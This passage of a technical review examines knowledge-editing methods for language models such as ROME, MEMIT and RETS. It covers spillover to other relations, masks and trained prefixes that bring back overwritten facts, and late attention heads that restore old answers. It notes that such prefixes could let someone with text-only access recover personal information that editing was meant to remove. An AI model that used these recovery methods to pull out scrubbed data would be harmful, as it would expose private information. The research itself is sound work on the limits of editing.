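Cao and colleagues' layer scores combine all the heads in a layer, so they don't show whether the relation in the prompt still influences the answer after an edit. Relation heads supply part of that influence. If they still work, editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should not change its answer about the tower's architect.

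### Relation heads before and after an edit

The ablations by Yao and colleagues showed that, on the French prompt, the unedited model's mover head ties the answer to France and its relation head ties it to languages. Relation heads may also influence what mover heads extract. Head 14 of layer 7 appears in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies, and on the French prompt it writes language words such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues found that the mover head in layer 14 gets most of its activation from this head. They suggest it works as a signal to the mover head, but they did not test this.

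No published study appears to have tracked relation heads through an edit. Yao and colleagues tracked only the mover head, and *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* removed heads that carry the old object. The behavior of relation heads after an edit therefore has to be inferred from the architecture and the edited model's answers.

In "The official language of France is", the relation words come before the subject. An edit that acts at "France" cannot affect them, so a relation head reads the same information from them as before. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the relation words come after the subject and may be partly affected by the edit.

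With either word order, the edited subject can draw attention away from the relation words. Suppose a relation head above the edited layer gives 60% of its attention to the relation words and 10% to the subject. If the edit raises the subject's attention score by 2, the relation words get 37% and the subject gets 45%, so the head writes about 39% less of what it reads from the relation words. Wang and colleagues found heads that attend too much to the subject after ROME edits, but not specifically relation heads.

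### Why an edit should reach other relations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, trace the problem to token order. When the subject comes first, its last token cannot attend to the relation words that follow, so the key at that token contains no information about the relation. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that in GPT-J the keys for two different facts about the same subject have a cosine similarity close to 1.

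The edit should therefore take effect whenever the subject's name appears. Rewordings of the edited question should trigger it, but so should questions about the subject's other relations. An alias should trigger it only if the model's key for the alias resembles the key for the original name.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and found that it performed best at the last subject token in the middle layers. CounterFact has no questions about the subject's other relations, so spillover to those relations could not lower this position's score.

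An invented example with additive scores shows when spillover changes the answer. On "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", relation heads add 3 to the names of engineers and a mover head adds 4 to "Eiffel", for a total of 7. On a question about the tower's location, relation heads add 3 to cities and a mover head adds 4 to "Paris". The edit adds the same amount to "Rome" on both questions.

| Amount the edit adds | Location question | Architect question |
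|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rome 8, Paris 7 | Rome 5, Eiffel 7 |
| 9 | Rome 12, Paris 7 | Rome 9, Eiffel 7 |

Any amount between 4 and 7 changes the model's answer about the location but not its answer about the architect. The width of this range, 3, equals the amount the relation heads add.

ROME's search can easily overshoot it, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of "Rome" rises, even after "Rome" has overtaken "Paris". If these are the only two candidates, a probability of 99% requires a lead of about 4.6 logits. "Paris" starts 4 logits ahead, so the edit has to add 8.6. An edit of that strength also gives "Rome" a probability of 83% on the architect question if "Eiffel" is the only competitor.

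Edits carry over more easily to paraphrases. Relation heads raise the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" equally, so the gap between them stays the same even if a reworded question activates those heads only weakly.

### Scores for paraphrases, aliases and other relations

Cao and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of 120 edits, one from CounterFact and one from Popular, the part of the RippleEdits benchmark that covers well-known entities. On Popular, relation specificity measures whether other facts about the subject survive the edit. For example, after an edit that changes who the model names as the musician Prince's sibling, the model should still name his mother correctly. The alias score measures whether the edit also works for other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson".

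| Model and method | CounterFact: edit success | CounterFact: paraphrases | Popular: edit success | Popular: relation specificity | Popular: aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning (layer 0) | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, in-context editing | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
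| LLaMA2-7B, ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuning (layer 21) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA2-7B, in-context editing | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

ROME's paraphrase scores fit the prediction. They are lower than the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL, probably because Cao and colleagues require the model to produce the new object, not just assign it a higher probability than the old one.

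MEMIT's paraphrase score of 0.45 in GPT-2 XL is probably low because many of the edits were weak. Only 81% succeeded on their own prompt, and an edit that barely succeeds there can easily fail when the wording changes. In LLaMA2-7B, where every MEMIT edit succeeded on its own prompt, the paraphrase score matches ROME's.

Fine-tuning at layer 0 scores 0.97 on the edit prompt but only 0.09 on paraphrases. This method has no separate key for the subject, so it can lower its loss by tying the answer to the wording of the training prompt. That explanation would fit the layer 0 edit in GPT-2 medium, where the MLP wrote the answer directly, better than it would fit the attention-heavy profile that Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL.

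ROME's relation specificity of 0.27 in GPT-2 XL is low, as predicted, but an unedited model would probably not score 1 on this test either. When Cao and colleagues steered MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, some settings produced the new object for at most 2% of edits and still scored only about 0.68–0.71. Relative to that level, ROME lowers the score by about 0.4. In LLaMA2-7B, ROME scores 0.53 and in-context editing scores 0.86, so ROME lowers the score by at least a third of a point.

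Spillover can also occur without a key for the subject. In-context editing uses no such key, yet it scores only 0.39 on relation specificity in GPT-2 XL, possibly because a small model repeats a recently stated object whatever the question. Fine-tuning scores higher, at 0.52, because only 30% of its edits succeeded and failed edits have little effect on other answers.

The alias scores suggest that ROME's key represents the entity to some extent, and not only the last token of its name. But some aliases contain the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince". A token's state doesn't depend on the tokens after it, so the edit takes full effect at "Prince" in both cases, and later attention heads can use the result. An alias that shares no words with the original name, such as "La Dame de Fer" for the Eiffel Tower, would be a stricter test.

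The alias metric also has a problem, because some steering settings scored 1.00 on it even though they produced the new object for fewer than 2% of edits. The score must therefore cover only a few of the cases or reflect something other than the edit, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.73 may not mean much.

### Wrong answers of the right type

A low relation specificity score shows that answers changed, but not that they changed to the new object. Liu and colleagues test for this directly with a measure called R-Specificity. They added unrelated facts about each edited subject to CounterFact, and R-Specificity is the share of these facts for which the model's original answer remains more probable than the new object. Unedited models score 100% because the test uses their own top answers.

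After ROME edits, the score was 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2. So in GPT-2 XL, the new object beat the original answer on 59% of questions unrelated to the edit. This result is the clearest support for the predicted spillover.

Liu and colleagues found a different kind of error when they used ROME to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. When asked which club he plays for, the edited model output "Shanghai Shenhua" instead of "FC Barcelona". Both are football clubs, so the relation in the prompt still determined the type of answer. The edit seems to have made Messi's vector resemble those of people connected with China.

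The additive example can produce the same error. Suppose the edit adds 5 to "Rome" and also 5 to "Nervi", an Italian engineer, because the tower's vector now resembles those of Italian buildings. On the architect question, "Rome" totals 5 and "Eiffel" totals 7. "Nervi" also gets 3 from the relation heads, which brings it to 8 and makes it the model's answer, so relation heads can contribute to a wrong answer even when they work correctly.

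R-Specificity misses some of these errors. If "FC Barcelona" stays more probable than "Chinese", the Messi question counts as a success even though the model now outputs a club in Shanghai. So the true rate of damage to other facts could be higher than the measured rate.

### Editing at the relation instead of the subject

If spillover occurs because the key lacks the relation, an edit at a later token should reduce it. To find a suitable position, Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the subject. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring a component at the last relation token, which was also the final token, raised the answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average. No other position raised it by more than 0.06 points. The evidence is much weaker in Llama-2, where even the last relation token raised it by only 0.06 points.

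They then read the final token through the logit lens. The share of top-ranked tokens that suited the relation rose up to layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and blocking MLPs reduced it much more than blocking attention did. MLPs at the final token therefore help promote answers of the right type, a role that the circuit account assigns to relation heads. These MLPs could still do this if an edit weakened a relation head.

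The editing method RETS changes an MLP in the later part of the network: layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama-2. By then, the key at the last relation token contains information about both the relation and the subject. But questions about the same relation for other subjects produce similar keys, so an edit could easily change the answers to those questions too.

To limit this, Liu and colleagues collect such keys as columns of a matrix Kᵣ and add a term to ROME's objective that penalizes changes to their outputs. The update becomes

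W' = W + Λ((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k*)ᵀ

with Λ again set so that W'k* = v*. In the earlier two-dimensional example, C was diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and k* was (2, 1). Suppose another subject has the key (2, 0). Under ROME, it receives 2/3 of the edit's change. Adding this key to the objective changes the first entry of the matrix from 2 to 6, and the share falls to (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4.

| Model and method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Other relations |
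|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the extra term | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

The results change as the key explanation predicts. An edit at the subject carries over to new wordings but also to other relations. An edit at the relation protects other relations but works on fewer paraphrases and, without the extra term, changes many answers about other subjects. RETS is not better than ROME overall, since in GPT-J its average over the four scores is slightly lower and its free text is more repetitive.

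RETS writes the new answer at the final token, in a layer above many of the heads that would normally extract it from the subject. It may protect other relations by bypassing those heads, so its better specificity does not mean that it uses the retrieval circuit more.

Researchers disagree about where to make such edits. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) reports that editing an early MLP, in layer 5, worked better for relation knowledge than editing a middle one, whereas RETS performs consistently only when it edits middle-to-late layers. An earlier comparison, *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023), found weaknesses in how existing methods edit relations.

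### Several edits to one subject

Edits that share a subject also share a key, so they should interfere with each other. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, S²RKE, to test this, because CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject. S²RKE averages 4.9, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects.

A first test on CounterFact used MEMIT to make a fixed number of edits to GPT-J, with one, two or three edits per subject. Edit success and paraphrase scores fell as the number of edits per subject rose, while specificity for other subjects and general text quality stayed about the same. Across six methods and three models, performance fell a lot only for ROME, MEMIT and PMET, which all write to a key for the subject. The other methods were less effective in general, so their scores could not fall as far.

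Duan and colleagues then compared edit sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences whose first and last edits had different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the subjects matched, so the last edit had damaged it.

In ROME, a second edit to the same subject can overwrite the first because both edits constrain the output for nearly the same key. The first edit sets Wk* = v₁, and the second sets Wk* = v₂. The first new fact survives only if v₂ also promotes that fact's object, which the search for v₂ does not require.

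MEMIT can make both edits in one batch, but then it compromises between them. Suppose two facts have the same key k and need output changes r₁ and r₂. With q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, the formula for a single layer gives

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) · q/(1 + 2q)

For q = 3, the subject's vector receives 43% of each change. With a single edit, it would receive 75% of that edit's change and none of the other.

MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues, avoids the conflict by searching for one value vector that satisfies all the new facts about a subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that models edited this way recall the facts perfectly when the prompt has the same form as during editing. This is indirect evidence that the relation still matters after an edit. A single vector at the subject yields several new objects, so the unchanged components above it must select among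 them according to the prompt. Spillover after an ordinary edit may therefore occur because its loss never requires this selection.

However, the selection is fragile, and the same models often fail when the prompt is a question or an instruction instead of a statement. Liu and colleagues studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 200 samples from S²RKE. They added random noise to the value vector and measured how large its norm could get before accuracy fell below 90%. The limit averaged 92.9 for single edits and 23.3 for merged edits.

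They attribute this drop to the number of conditions the vector has to meet. The gradients for different relations of the same subject are nearly perpendicular, so few vectors satisfy all the relations at once.

Changing the form of the prompt hardly changes the key (cosine similarity 0.88–0.92), but it shifts the edit's output by an average distance of 26.1. That distance is above the limit for merged edits but far below the limit for single edits, which fits single edits' high paraphrase scores.

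The comparison is only suggestive, because Liu and colleagues measured the limit with noise in random directions. For one subject, the merged update has rank one, so a different key can only make the same change stronger or weaker. A shift of 26 along that direction could do more or less damage than random noise of the same length.

They attribute much of the shift to the matrix C, because its inverse magnifies differences between keys in directions that are rare in ordinary text. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average shift to 17.4, below the limit. Their method, RoSE, makes this replacement and also searches for the value vector with prompts in several forms.

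C is meant to protect other subjects. Liu and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary because keys for different subjects have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.04. But closely related subjects can have much more similar keys even when the average is low, which may be why both methods that Yao and colleagues tested gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server.

Another approach is to specify which facts should survive. For an edit that changes the US president, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds the country's capital, currency, language and continent as constraints, and lets dependent facts change, such as who the First Lady is. This protects only the listed relations. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists edits to different relations of the same subject as an open problem.

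## Whether the old fact is overwritten or suppressed

After an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, the model may have lost the association with Paris, or the association may remain in the weights but be overridden by a stronger signal. Holmov and colleagues make the fullest case for the second possibility, the override hypothesis. They argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact by amplifying the new one, and that every edit does this through the same small set of weights.

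### What the equations replace

ROME requires W'k* = v*, so at one layer, the edit overwrites the old value Wk* that the matrix returned for the subject's key. MEMIT overwrites less because its target is the original state plus an added vector, and the sum still includes anything the original state encoded about Paris.

Neither method changes the attention heads or the MLPs in other layers, which may also hold parts of the old association. At the edited layer, the edit has only a fraction of its full effect on a key that differs from k*. An input that moves the key far enough from k* should therefore bring back the old answer, if the rest of the model still supports it.

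A test of whether the old fact survives an edit must not supply the old answer. Restoring the original weights would bring back "Paris" even if the edit had destroyed every trace of it, and a prompt that mentions Paris could do the same. A mask or prompt learned only from other facts gives better evidence because it contains nothing about the fact being tested.

### One mask for thousands of edits

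The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found suggests that models can retrieve a fact by several routes. Changing a single layer should therefore not be enough to change the answer, yet single-layer edits do change it. To explain this, Holmov and colleagues proposed that all edits overpower those routes in the same way, and they searched for the weights involved.

Their tool is a mask K, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix W'. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written W' ⊙ K, sets some edited weights to zero and keeps the rest. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits from CounterFact, covering ten relations. Each edit had its own W', which stayed fixed while gradient descent adjusted the mask. During training, K's entries could take any value between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turned them into zeros and ones.

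The loss combines three terms:

- **Restoration**, L_R = −[log P(o) − log P(o*)], which is negative when the masked model prefers the old object.
- **Sparsity**, L_S, the share of weights that the mask removes.
- **Behavior preservation**, L_KL, the KL divergence between the outputs of the unedited model and the masked one.

L = β·L_KL + max(0, L_S − 0.10) + max(0, L_R + 3)

The sparsity penalty is zero when the mask removes at most 10% of the weights. The restoration penalty is zero only when o is at least e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as o*. For example, if o has a probability of 0.02 and o* has 0.5, the penalty is ln 25 + 3 ≈ 6.2. The KL term always applies. Matching the unedited model on an edit prompt means returning to its old prediction, so this term may also help with restoration.

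For MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained the mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on a separate batch of 1,000. For ROME, they tested the mask on 1,700 unseen edits with the same ten relations. In the table, "old object ahead" is the share of edits for which P(o) > P(o*), and "same top token" is the share for which the masked and unedited models make the same top prediction. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

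| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old object ahead, training | Old object ahead, unseen | Same top token, unseen | Perplexity: unedited / edited / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
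| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

Before masking, the old object was ahead in at most 7.2% of edits. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations absent from training, though less well in LLaMA-3.2 (59%) than in GPT-2 XL (77%).

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, applied the same technique to MEMIT and four related methods. Depending on the model and method, the masks restored the unedited model's top prediction for 62–83% of unseen facts.

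A mask trained on other facts cannot contain the location of the Eiffel Tower, so when the mask restores the answer "Paris", that information must still be in the edited model. This is good evidence that edits leave much of the old association in place. The claims about how edits suppress it need a closer look.

### Preference and recall

The "old object ahead" score compares only the old and new objects. In the ROME paper's baseline, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the old object on about 78% of CounterFact prompts, so a score of 82% means the mask roughly restores the unedited model's preference. But a model can have that preference without knowing the fact. It might rank "France" above "Japan" as the location of a village it has never encountered, just because the name sounds French.

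Baser and colleagues measured how often unedited models answer CounterFact prompts correctly, using another language model as the judge. GPT-2 XL did so for 21.7% of facts, GPT-J for 33.0% and Llama 3 for 52.8%. If the facts that Holmov and colleagues tested are similar, then for most of them GPT-2 XL had no firm answer that an edit could erase or suppress.

The top-token measure is stricter about behavior but does not measure recall either, because the unedited model's top prediction may be a filler word. In the MEMIT result for GPT-2 XL, the top tokens matched for 78% of facts, but the old object was ahead of the new one for only 74%. The old object would be ahead whenever it was the top token, so the mask restored some other prediction for at least 4% of facts. Testing only facts that the unedited model answers correctly would avoid both problems.

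### What the mask removes

Each edited weight is the sum of an original weight and the edit's update. Setting it to zero removes both, so a successful mask might work by deleting the edit or by deleting part of the original layer.

The study's appendix suggests that the mask acts mainly on the original weights. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the removed weights had received large updates. The average update to the removed weights was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix in GPT-2 XL, and about a seventh in LLaMA-3.2. The mask therefore leaves most of the update in place.

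An invented example shows how such a mask could still reverse an edit. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, 3 and −2, so it equals 1. The edit adds 0.1 to the first weight and 4 to the second, which raises the output to 5.1. Deleting the first weight lowers the output by 3.1, to 2, which is close to its old value. Only 0.1 of that drop comes from removing part of the edit, and the other 3 comes from removing the original weight. The 4 that the edit added to the second weight is still there.

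This would also explain why one mask works for thousands of edits. The updates differ because each depends on its own subject and new object, but every edited matrix contains the same original W. Holmov and colleagues infer from the shared mask that different edits depend on the same weights, but the mask could instead work through W, the component that no edit changed.

They compared their learned mask with simpler ways of choosing weights. Zeroing the 30% of weights with the largest updates reversed over 90% of edits. When they instead chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, zeroing those weights worked far better than restoring their pre-edit values. Deleting original weights therefore contributes to some reversals. The study does not report a test that restores the weights selected by the learned mask instead of zeroing them.

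It also does not include random masks of the same size. The closest comparison removed whole rows or columns according to their size or activity, and reversing 90% of edits this way required removing 90–100% of the weights. Deleting an arbitrary tenth of the layer is therefore unlikely to reverse most edits, but removing randomly chosen individual weights would test this directly.

Baser and colleagues applied the masks to unedited models, where there was no edit to remove. The results differed between models:

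| Model | Correct answers without a mask | With masks trained for five editing methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7% | 4.4–14.3% |
| GPT-J | 33.0% | 26.5–28.9% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 52.8% | 48.9–53.7% |

The masks delete weights that ordinary recall depends on in GPT-2 XL, but they do little damage in Llama 3, where they still restore the old top prediction for 62–78% of edited facts. The objection is therefore strongest for GPT-2 XL, where Holmov and colleagues found the clearest signal.

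Even there, the mask corrects some damage. It lowered the perplexity of ROME-edited GPT-2 XL from 44.5 to 25.7. After one edit that had raised perplexity to almost 22 million, the mask lowered it to 55. It also moved the activations of the five most heavily pruned output dimensions back toward their values in the unedited model. So deleting original weights can counteract an edit's effects, but that does not show that the edit was stored in those weights.

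### Attention's contribution and attention weights

To explain how edits suppress the old fact, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer adds to the answer's logit, averaged over 1,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP contributed 0.13 before the edit and 4.55 afterwards. Attention contributions then rose sharply in the layers above. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed less, and attention contributions rose later, in layers 19–21. MLP contributions above the edited layer followed broadly similar curves for old and new facts. The masks removed the rise in attention contributions and left most MLP contributions unchanged.

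Holmov and colleagues call this rise "overattention" and conclude that edits hijack attention while the MLPs still process the old fact. But they measured what attention adds to the logit, not where the heads attend, so the rise could come from stronger value vectors alone.

When Wang and colleagues penalized excess attention weights, almost all edits still succeeded on their own prompts, so excess attention weights don't seem necessary for an edit to succeed. If "overattention" means only a larger contribution from the subject, it is close to what any successful edit at the subject must produce.

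The 35-fold increase at the edited layer also overstates the change, because the starting value was so small. An unedited model builds its answer over many layers, so no single MLP has to contribute much, while ROME has to make the whole change in one. The increase of 4.42 logits, if it reached the output unchanged, would multiply the odds of the new object by about 83. That is a strong signal, but it would be fairer to compare it with the combined contribution of all layers to a true fact than with the contribution of one layer.

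The similar MLP curves fit both hypotheses. If later MLPs affect the new object in the edited model much as they affect the old object in the unedited one, they may be processing a newly retrieved answer in the usual way. The curves would support continued processing of the old fact only if they showed the MLPs still promoting "Paris" while attention promotes "Rome".

### Editing with the mask in place

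In another test, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. Edit success fell from 98% to 38%, and the drop was similar across relations. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed.

Part of this drop follows from the algebra. If the mask also covers the updated matrix, ROME cannot use the entries that the mask sets to zero, and W'k* = v* may no longer hold. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the edited matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), changed the output for k* = (2, 1) from (2, 1) to (2, 4). With the lower-left entry set to zero, the output changes only to (2, 2), a third of the intended change. A random mask would also remove part of an edit's effect, so the 38% needs a comparison with random masks that set the same number of weights to zero.

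The mask was also trained to make edited models prefer the old object, so it should weaken new edits that resemble those in training. When it was applied after editing, the model still preferred the new object in about 18% of unseen cases. The figure was 38% when the mask was present from the beginning, which suggests that ROME can partly work around it, although the two tests may define success differently. The experiment shows that this mask obstructs ROME, but not that every successful edit needs the masked weights.

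### Recovering the old answer without changing weights

Baser and colleagues avoid the problem of deleted weights with MEMENTO, which changes only the model's input. They place 16 trainable vectors before the prompt's token embeddings. Training raises the probability of the old object and its lead over the new one. It also keeps the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model and limits changes on unrelated text. The same vectors, learned from 1,000 edited facts, are then used for all other facts.

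In tests on 1,000 unseen facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, after edits with MEMIT and four related methods, the vectors restored the models' old top prediction for 80.07% of facts on average. A version that used 16 ordinary text tokens instead of free vectors restored it for 49.0%. If developers use editing to remove personal information, someone with only a text interface could therefore recover some of it with such a prompt.

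The vectors also raised the share of correct answers in unedited GPT-J, from 33.0% to between 51.5% and 62.1% depending on which editing method they had been trained on, so they do more than undo edits. They seem to make a model more likely to state a factual answer instead of something vaguer. Some of the recovery in edited models probably has the same cause.

Baser and colleagues measured the length of the vector ΔWk that the MEMIT update adds at the last subject token, summed over the edited layers. Putting the learned vectors in front of the prompt reduced this total by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The weights had not changed, so the drop must come from the keys. The learned vectors move the key k away from the one used for the edit, so the weight change ΔW contributes much less.

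The rest of the network then behaves almost as if there were no edit. Without the learned vectors, the final-layer states of the edited and unedited models at the last prompt token had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 in the three models. With the same vectors in front of both models' prompts, the similarities rose to 0.993, 0.991 and 0.987. The logit lens shows the old answer becoming more likely in later layers, at about the same stage as in the unedited model.

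The weaker update alone cannot explain recovery, because it weakened about as much for facts the model did not recover. Perhaps the model never had a firm answer for those facts, or the small remaining part of the edit was enough to keep the old answer from returning. The experiment shows that the model can still produce many old answers once an input stops triggering the edit. It is weaker evidence about whether the old association is active when the edit works normally.

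### Prompts that mention the old answer

Ordinary text can also bring an old answer back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. The researchers used three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

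The table gives the percentage of CounterFact prompts on which edited models returned to the old answer.

| Model and method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 56.0 | 52.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 34.5 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 59.5 | 48.7 | 68.5 |
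| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 74.2 | 79.5 | 66.3 |

Edit success on the plain prompts was at least 98% in all these settings. The researchers built the test set from prompts that had already brought the old answer back after a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit, so the percentages do not show how often edits fail in general. (MEND trains a separate network to compute weight changes.) They started from facts that the unedited models answered correctly, so in this test there was an old answer to recover.

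To locate the reversal, they ran each edited model with and without the added text. They then copied the residual stream from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer and one token position at a time. Copying the state at the last subject token mainly had an effect in the earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the new object. Copying it at the final token had an effect in the later layers, where the old object overtook the new one. When they first zeroed selected late attention layers, such as layer 27 in LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, the old object no longer overtook the new one.

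The added text thus seems to weaken the new value at the subject, and late attention then supplies the old answer. Logit lens results for LLaMA3-8B support the first part, since the new object had a lower probability at the last subject token in roughly layers 5–15 when the text was present. A change in the subject's key could cause this drop, as it does with MEMENTO.

The source of the old answer is less certain. At the last subject token, the old object ranked behind the new one throughout the earlier layers, so there is little sign that the subject's vector supplied it there. Late heads might retrieve it from their own weights or from information added to the subject later. But all three kinds of text are built around the old object, so the heads could instead copy its name from the prompt.

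A prompt about a third object would help show whether the edited model copies its answer from the context or recalls it from its weights. If the model answered "Madrid" after reading a summary of Madrid, it would be copying, but if it returned to "Paris", the answer would have to come from the weights. The study reports no such control, so its prompts provide weaker evidence that the old fact survives than a mask or prefix learned from other facts does.

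### The late heads and their output directions

The researchers also looked for the heads that write the old object. They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the final token and zeroed every head that gave the old object a probability above 0.1. In LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, this reduced the old object's average output probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new object's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The new object's probability rose most in Qwen2.5-7B after MEMIT edits, from 12.2% to 26.1%, while the old object's fell from 57.5% to 32.4%.

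The heads therefore cause only part of the reversal. The old object remained more probable on average in all three models, after both ROME and MEMIT edits. Other heads may also contribute, or later layers may compensate for the missing output.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* then divides each head's output into directions. Singular value decomposition writes the head's output matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. For an input x, the output is

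z = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ, with λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

The directions uᵢ are fixed, and the input determines how much of each the head writes. The researchers set one coefficient λᵢ at a time to zero and ranked the directions by how much this lowered the old object's probability in the head's output.

In one head of LLaMA3-8B (layer 27, head 20), the top 5% of directions together placed the old object among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64.4% of cases and the new object in 4.6%. In another (layer 23, head 27), the old object reached the top five in just 6.1% of cases. Removing the top 10% of directions from the selected heads during the run lowered the old object's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new object's from 16.1% to 22.7%.

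The researchers conclude that certain directions encode the old knowledge. However, they selected these directions for supporting the old object, so the directions naturally decode to it more often than to the new one. Even a head that can copy any city name needs output directions that can write "Paris". The information that this particular answer should be "Paris" could instead be in x, which depends on the prompt.

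They found a similar pattern in models trained to forget facts. With an optimized suffix after the prompt, removing the top 10% of directions reduced the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. The suffixes don't settle whether the models still store the facts either, because the researchers optimized them to elicit those answers.

### Using the old route while leaving the old fact

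An edit can send the new answer ("Rome") through the usual mover heads and still leave the old association ("Paris") in the model. Finding the old fact in an edited model is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis that edits use the existing route.

Suppose a mover head originally adds 4 to "Paris". After an edit, it adds 9 to "Rome". The old value may still be in the subject's vector beside the new one, as MEMIT's target would allow, or the new value may have replaced it completely. Now suppose a different input reduces the edit's effect to 18% of its full size, as a fall of 82% would. Leaving normalization aside, the head's contributions are:

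| | Old value remains beside the new one | New value replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Full edit | Paris 4, Rome 9 | Paris 0, Rome 9 |
| 18% of the edit | Paris 4, Rome 1.6 | Paris 3.3, Rome 1.6 |

In both columns, the same head carries the answer, and "Paris" returns when the edit weakens. In the second column, the edit had completely replaced the old value at the subject, but only for inputs that fully triggered it. The original weights still produce the old value for other keys. Recovering the old answer with a mask or prefix therefore cannot show whether the old association was competing with the new one before the mask or prefix was applied.

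Measuring the head on the ordinary edit prompt would distinguish the columns. If the head still adds about 4 to the raw logit of "Paris", the old answer reaches the final token and is outweighed there. If it adds almost nothing, the edit has removed the old answer from the head's input. An intermediate result would be harder to interpret, because normalization can shrink the old contribution even when the old value is still present.

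## Questions that need two steps of recall

After an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, a model usually answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain. But in an example from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the edited model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The question doesn't mention Spain, the name at which ROME and MEMIT place the edit, so the model has to recall the country before it can recall the capital. Baser and colleagues needed trained vectors to stop an edit from taking effect, but an indirect question in ordinary language may do the same.

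### Two tests for chained facts

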